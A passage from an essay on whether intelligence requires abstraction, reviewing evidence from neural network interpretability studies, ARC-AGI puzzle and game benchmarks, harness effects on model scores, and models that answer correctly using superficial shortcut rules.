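General-purpose models have also begun to compete with systems designed for robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6 per cent. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 did better than most AI systems built to control robots, even though it had no explicit training for some of the tasks. If independent tests confirm this, it would be another case of the pattern Sutton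 describes, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses a compact representation to control the robot.

### Could anything count against the claim?

Konidaris thinks that systems that learn from raw images probably form their own abstractions, even though they seem to do without the ones he considers necessary. A deep network processes its input through many layers, and its choice depends only on the last one. He thinks this strongly favors transforming the input into a representation suited to the task, so the network's success probably comes at least partly from abstraction.

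But this reply would fit any success. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead used abstraction to explain failures. They attributed the weaknesses of networks trained by reinforcement learning to a lack of sufficiently general abstractions. One of their examples is a game in which food sits on a tall pillar, and the player can knock it off by pushing a box into the pillar. In a study of children aged six to ten, 42 per cent solved this task, while none of the AI agents did. The children had years of experience with real objects, so the comparison wasn't equal.

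Both explanations may be right. But if researchers infer abstraction whenever a system succeeds and a lack of it whenever a system fails, no result can count against the claim that intelligence needs abstraction. To test that claim, they need evidence of abstraction other than the system's success.

Having many layers isn't a sign that a network abstracts, because layers can also store cases one by one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard image networks on 50,000 photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned every label, although no rule connected the labels to the photographs, and did no better than chance on new photographs. Whether the layers do more than store cases depends on the data and the training.

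Another possible sign of abstraction is that a network discards information between input and output, but a network can generalise well without its layers doing this. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes a network whose layers never merge different inputs, so running it backwards from just before the final classification step recovers the original photograph exactly. The network sorted photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a similar ordinary network.

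The final step does merge photographs by assigning many of them to one category, but so does every program that sorts photographs into categories, including a lookup table. A better argument for abstraction is that the layers rearranged the information so that a simple final step could discard most of it. The monkeys' neurons encoded context in a similar way.

Researchers can sometimes find such an arrangement by examining a network's internal workings. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered these correctly but failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too.

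By then the network represented each number as positions on a few circles and added two numbers by adding their angles, so that sums wrapped around like hours on a clock. The network failed when Nanda and colleagues removed these components from its calculations, and its predictions improved when they removed everything else. This is much stronger evidence than a correct answer, because they identified a specific rule and showed that the network's success depended on it. The rule is compact in bits but, like long multiplication, it doesn't merge problems that have different answers.

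Konidaris's reply would be testable if someone stated in advance what a network should ignore. For example, a robot that plays chess from camera images should ignore the lighting and the style of the pieces. Researchers could train a decoder to read the position from the network's last layers under one kind of lighting, then test it under another. They could also alter the part of the representation that seems to stand for a pawn on e4 and check whether the robot's moves change as they should. A robot that played well on unfamiliar boards but failed every such test would be a counterexample. Passing would show that the robot abstracts, but not that every successful robot must.

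### What prediction teaches a model

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so it isn't obvious what they will group together. Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the models' groupings with people's. They used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments in which people had judged how well things fit 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They then clustered each model's representations of these items and compared the clusters with the human categories.

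The models' clusters matched the human categories far better than chance. But the models only weakly reflected which members people find typical, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues also scored both sets of groupings with a measure based on rate-distortion theory, which adds the number of bits that a category gives about an item to the spread of the items within each category. A lower total means more efficient compression, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. They conclude that language models are biased towards compression, while people keep distinctions that are useful in other ways.

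The evidence for broad categories is stronger than the evidence for this contrast. The score measures spread within the models' own representations, and the clustering method is designed to find groups with as little spread as possible, so human categories could hardly do better on that measure. Human categories may also be very efficient for what people do with them.

A model can also predict well without learning the law that produces its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network predicted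 the force poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they found strange ones that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

This shows that the network had not organised its knowledge around Newton's law, but it may still have had a compact description of orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them, using a few simple rules that don't involve force. A network that only has to predict positions might learn something similar, or it might learn separate rules for different kinds of orbit.

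Vafa and colleagues trained such networks to predict a legal next move from sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and then trained them on new tasks about the board. The models tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were in different places. This is a state abstraction that suits the original training task but is poor for working out where the pieces are. The models' failure on new tasks here seems to come from abstracting for the wrong purpose rather than from not abstracting.

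Correct output can also come from a badly organised network. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that draw practically the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness or colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other to reproduce that picture by the usual method, adjusting all the weights to reduce the error.

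In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the skull at once. Only the Picbreeder network had a separate, reusable component for the mouth, although nobody could tell this from the pictures.

Each of these networks had to produce only one picture, so conventional training didn't reward learning what mouths have in common. Large models train on a huge variety of cases, which may encourage better organisation. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same fault, but their main experiments don't test this. The experiments do show that a perfect result on the training task is weak evidence of how a network represents it. A network's behaviour on new tasks is more informative.

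### Puzzles with a new rule each time

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and initial knowledge. To measure this, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, which allows 10⁹⁰⁰ different grids of the largest size, far too many to store an answer for each.

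ARC tests whether a solver can find a rule from a few examples, but it doesn't dictate how. One entry, CompressARC, trains a small network on only the puzzle it is solving, searches for the shortest description of the grids, and uses that description to fill in the missing grid. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, CompressARC solved roughly 20 to 34 per cent of tasks in the original version, ARC-AGI-1. This is unusually direct evidence that a description that is compact in bits can support generalisation. But CompressARC solved only about 4 per cent of tasks in the harder ARC-AGI-2, so either its search missed the right descriptions or those puzzles require knowledge that one puzzle can't provide.

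In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that compress the examples, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task.

Designers can also build the structure of the puzzles into a network. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that keeps track of the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trains on altered copies of the puzzles. Cognizant reports that the model solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks after a little over four hours on a single chip. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17 per cent. Built-in knowledge still seems to help when computation is scarce, which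 is consistent with Sutton's argument.

AI systems now score much higher on both versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. The winner of the 2026 contest, whose entries had to run without internet access, scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt while they work on a task. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, reports that four teams passed the contest's threshold of 85 per cent.

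### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People with no training solved all 135 games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, with a maximum of 1. The person used for comparison is the second best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 per cent. An AI that tries everything therefore scores almost nothing, although it can think for any length of time between actions.

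The best model at the launch scored 0.50 per cent after ARC Prize rescored the results. Later in the spring, newer models still scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember.

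| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March (rescored) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

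The December figures come from Faisal, and OpenAI measured the 38.3 per cent itself.

ARC Prize's standard harness for GPT-6 Astra lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect result to this second harness, but the harness contains no knowledge of the games. Chollet accepts general settings of this kind if they are available to every customer, but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

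The distinction matters for Sutton's argument. In a test with researchers from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a handmade harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The harness's designers had supplied an abstraction that fitted only the familiar game. A general memory, by contrast, helped GPT-6 Astra in games that nobody had prepared it for.

The gap between the two harnesses also suggests that the models' own notes leave out too much. With the same trained weights, Astra scored 37 percentage points higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning as well as its notes. OpenAI had found the same effect in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but its test also changed two things at once by retaining the reasoning and condensing old material, so we can't determine from these scores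 how much each contributed.

According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for best paper with a method that gives a model the complete record of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that record with code. The method resembles Hintzman's model, in which an agent summarises its stored examples only when it needs to.

Yet the most successful models also seem to build compact descriptions of the games. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

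These observations are the clearest sign so far that leading AI systems abstract explicitly when they meet something new. The models devised these abstractions themselves, because nobody gave them the rules or the notation. But ARC Prize only observed the abstractions alongside high scores and didn't prevent a model from using them, so we don't know how much the scores depend on them. The models have far too many parameters to be called compact, and their training may have included many similar games. Their description of a single game does look compact, and Konidaris expects a general agent to build such a description for each new task.

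### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can get an ARC puzzle right without finding the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Suppose the intended rule is to remove the shape nearest the top, but in every example that shape is also the smallest. A solver that removes the smallest shape will give the right answer if the same coincidence holds in the test grid. It has still abstracted a rule, but that rule will fail on grids where the smallest shape is not the one nearest the top.

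In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases with 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside" and "above". They asked several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, for both the answer and the rule behind it. People judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fit the examples without capturing that concept, or was wrong.

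When the models received the grids as text, the best of them answered correctly about as often as people did. But their rules relied on superficial regularities more often than people's rules did, so accuracy alone overstated how well the models understood the concepts. When they received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but it understated what they had grasped, because they still often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it correctly.

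The models Beger and colleagues tested are more than a year old, and stronger ones may rely less on shortcuts. The study also depends on the rules the models gave, which may not be the ones that produced their answers. A more decisive test would use new grids for which the intended rule and the likely shortcut give different answers.

Results from a private set of puzzle games called Witness suggest that the problem remains. According to The Decoder's report on Opus 5, the model stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move. It scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. A model that recognises a familiar kind of game has a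 useful abstraction, but it may have learned it from many examples in training. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a model can form a new abstraction from a few minutes of play.
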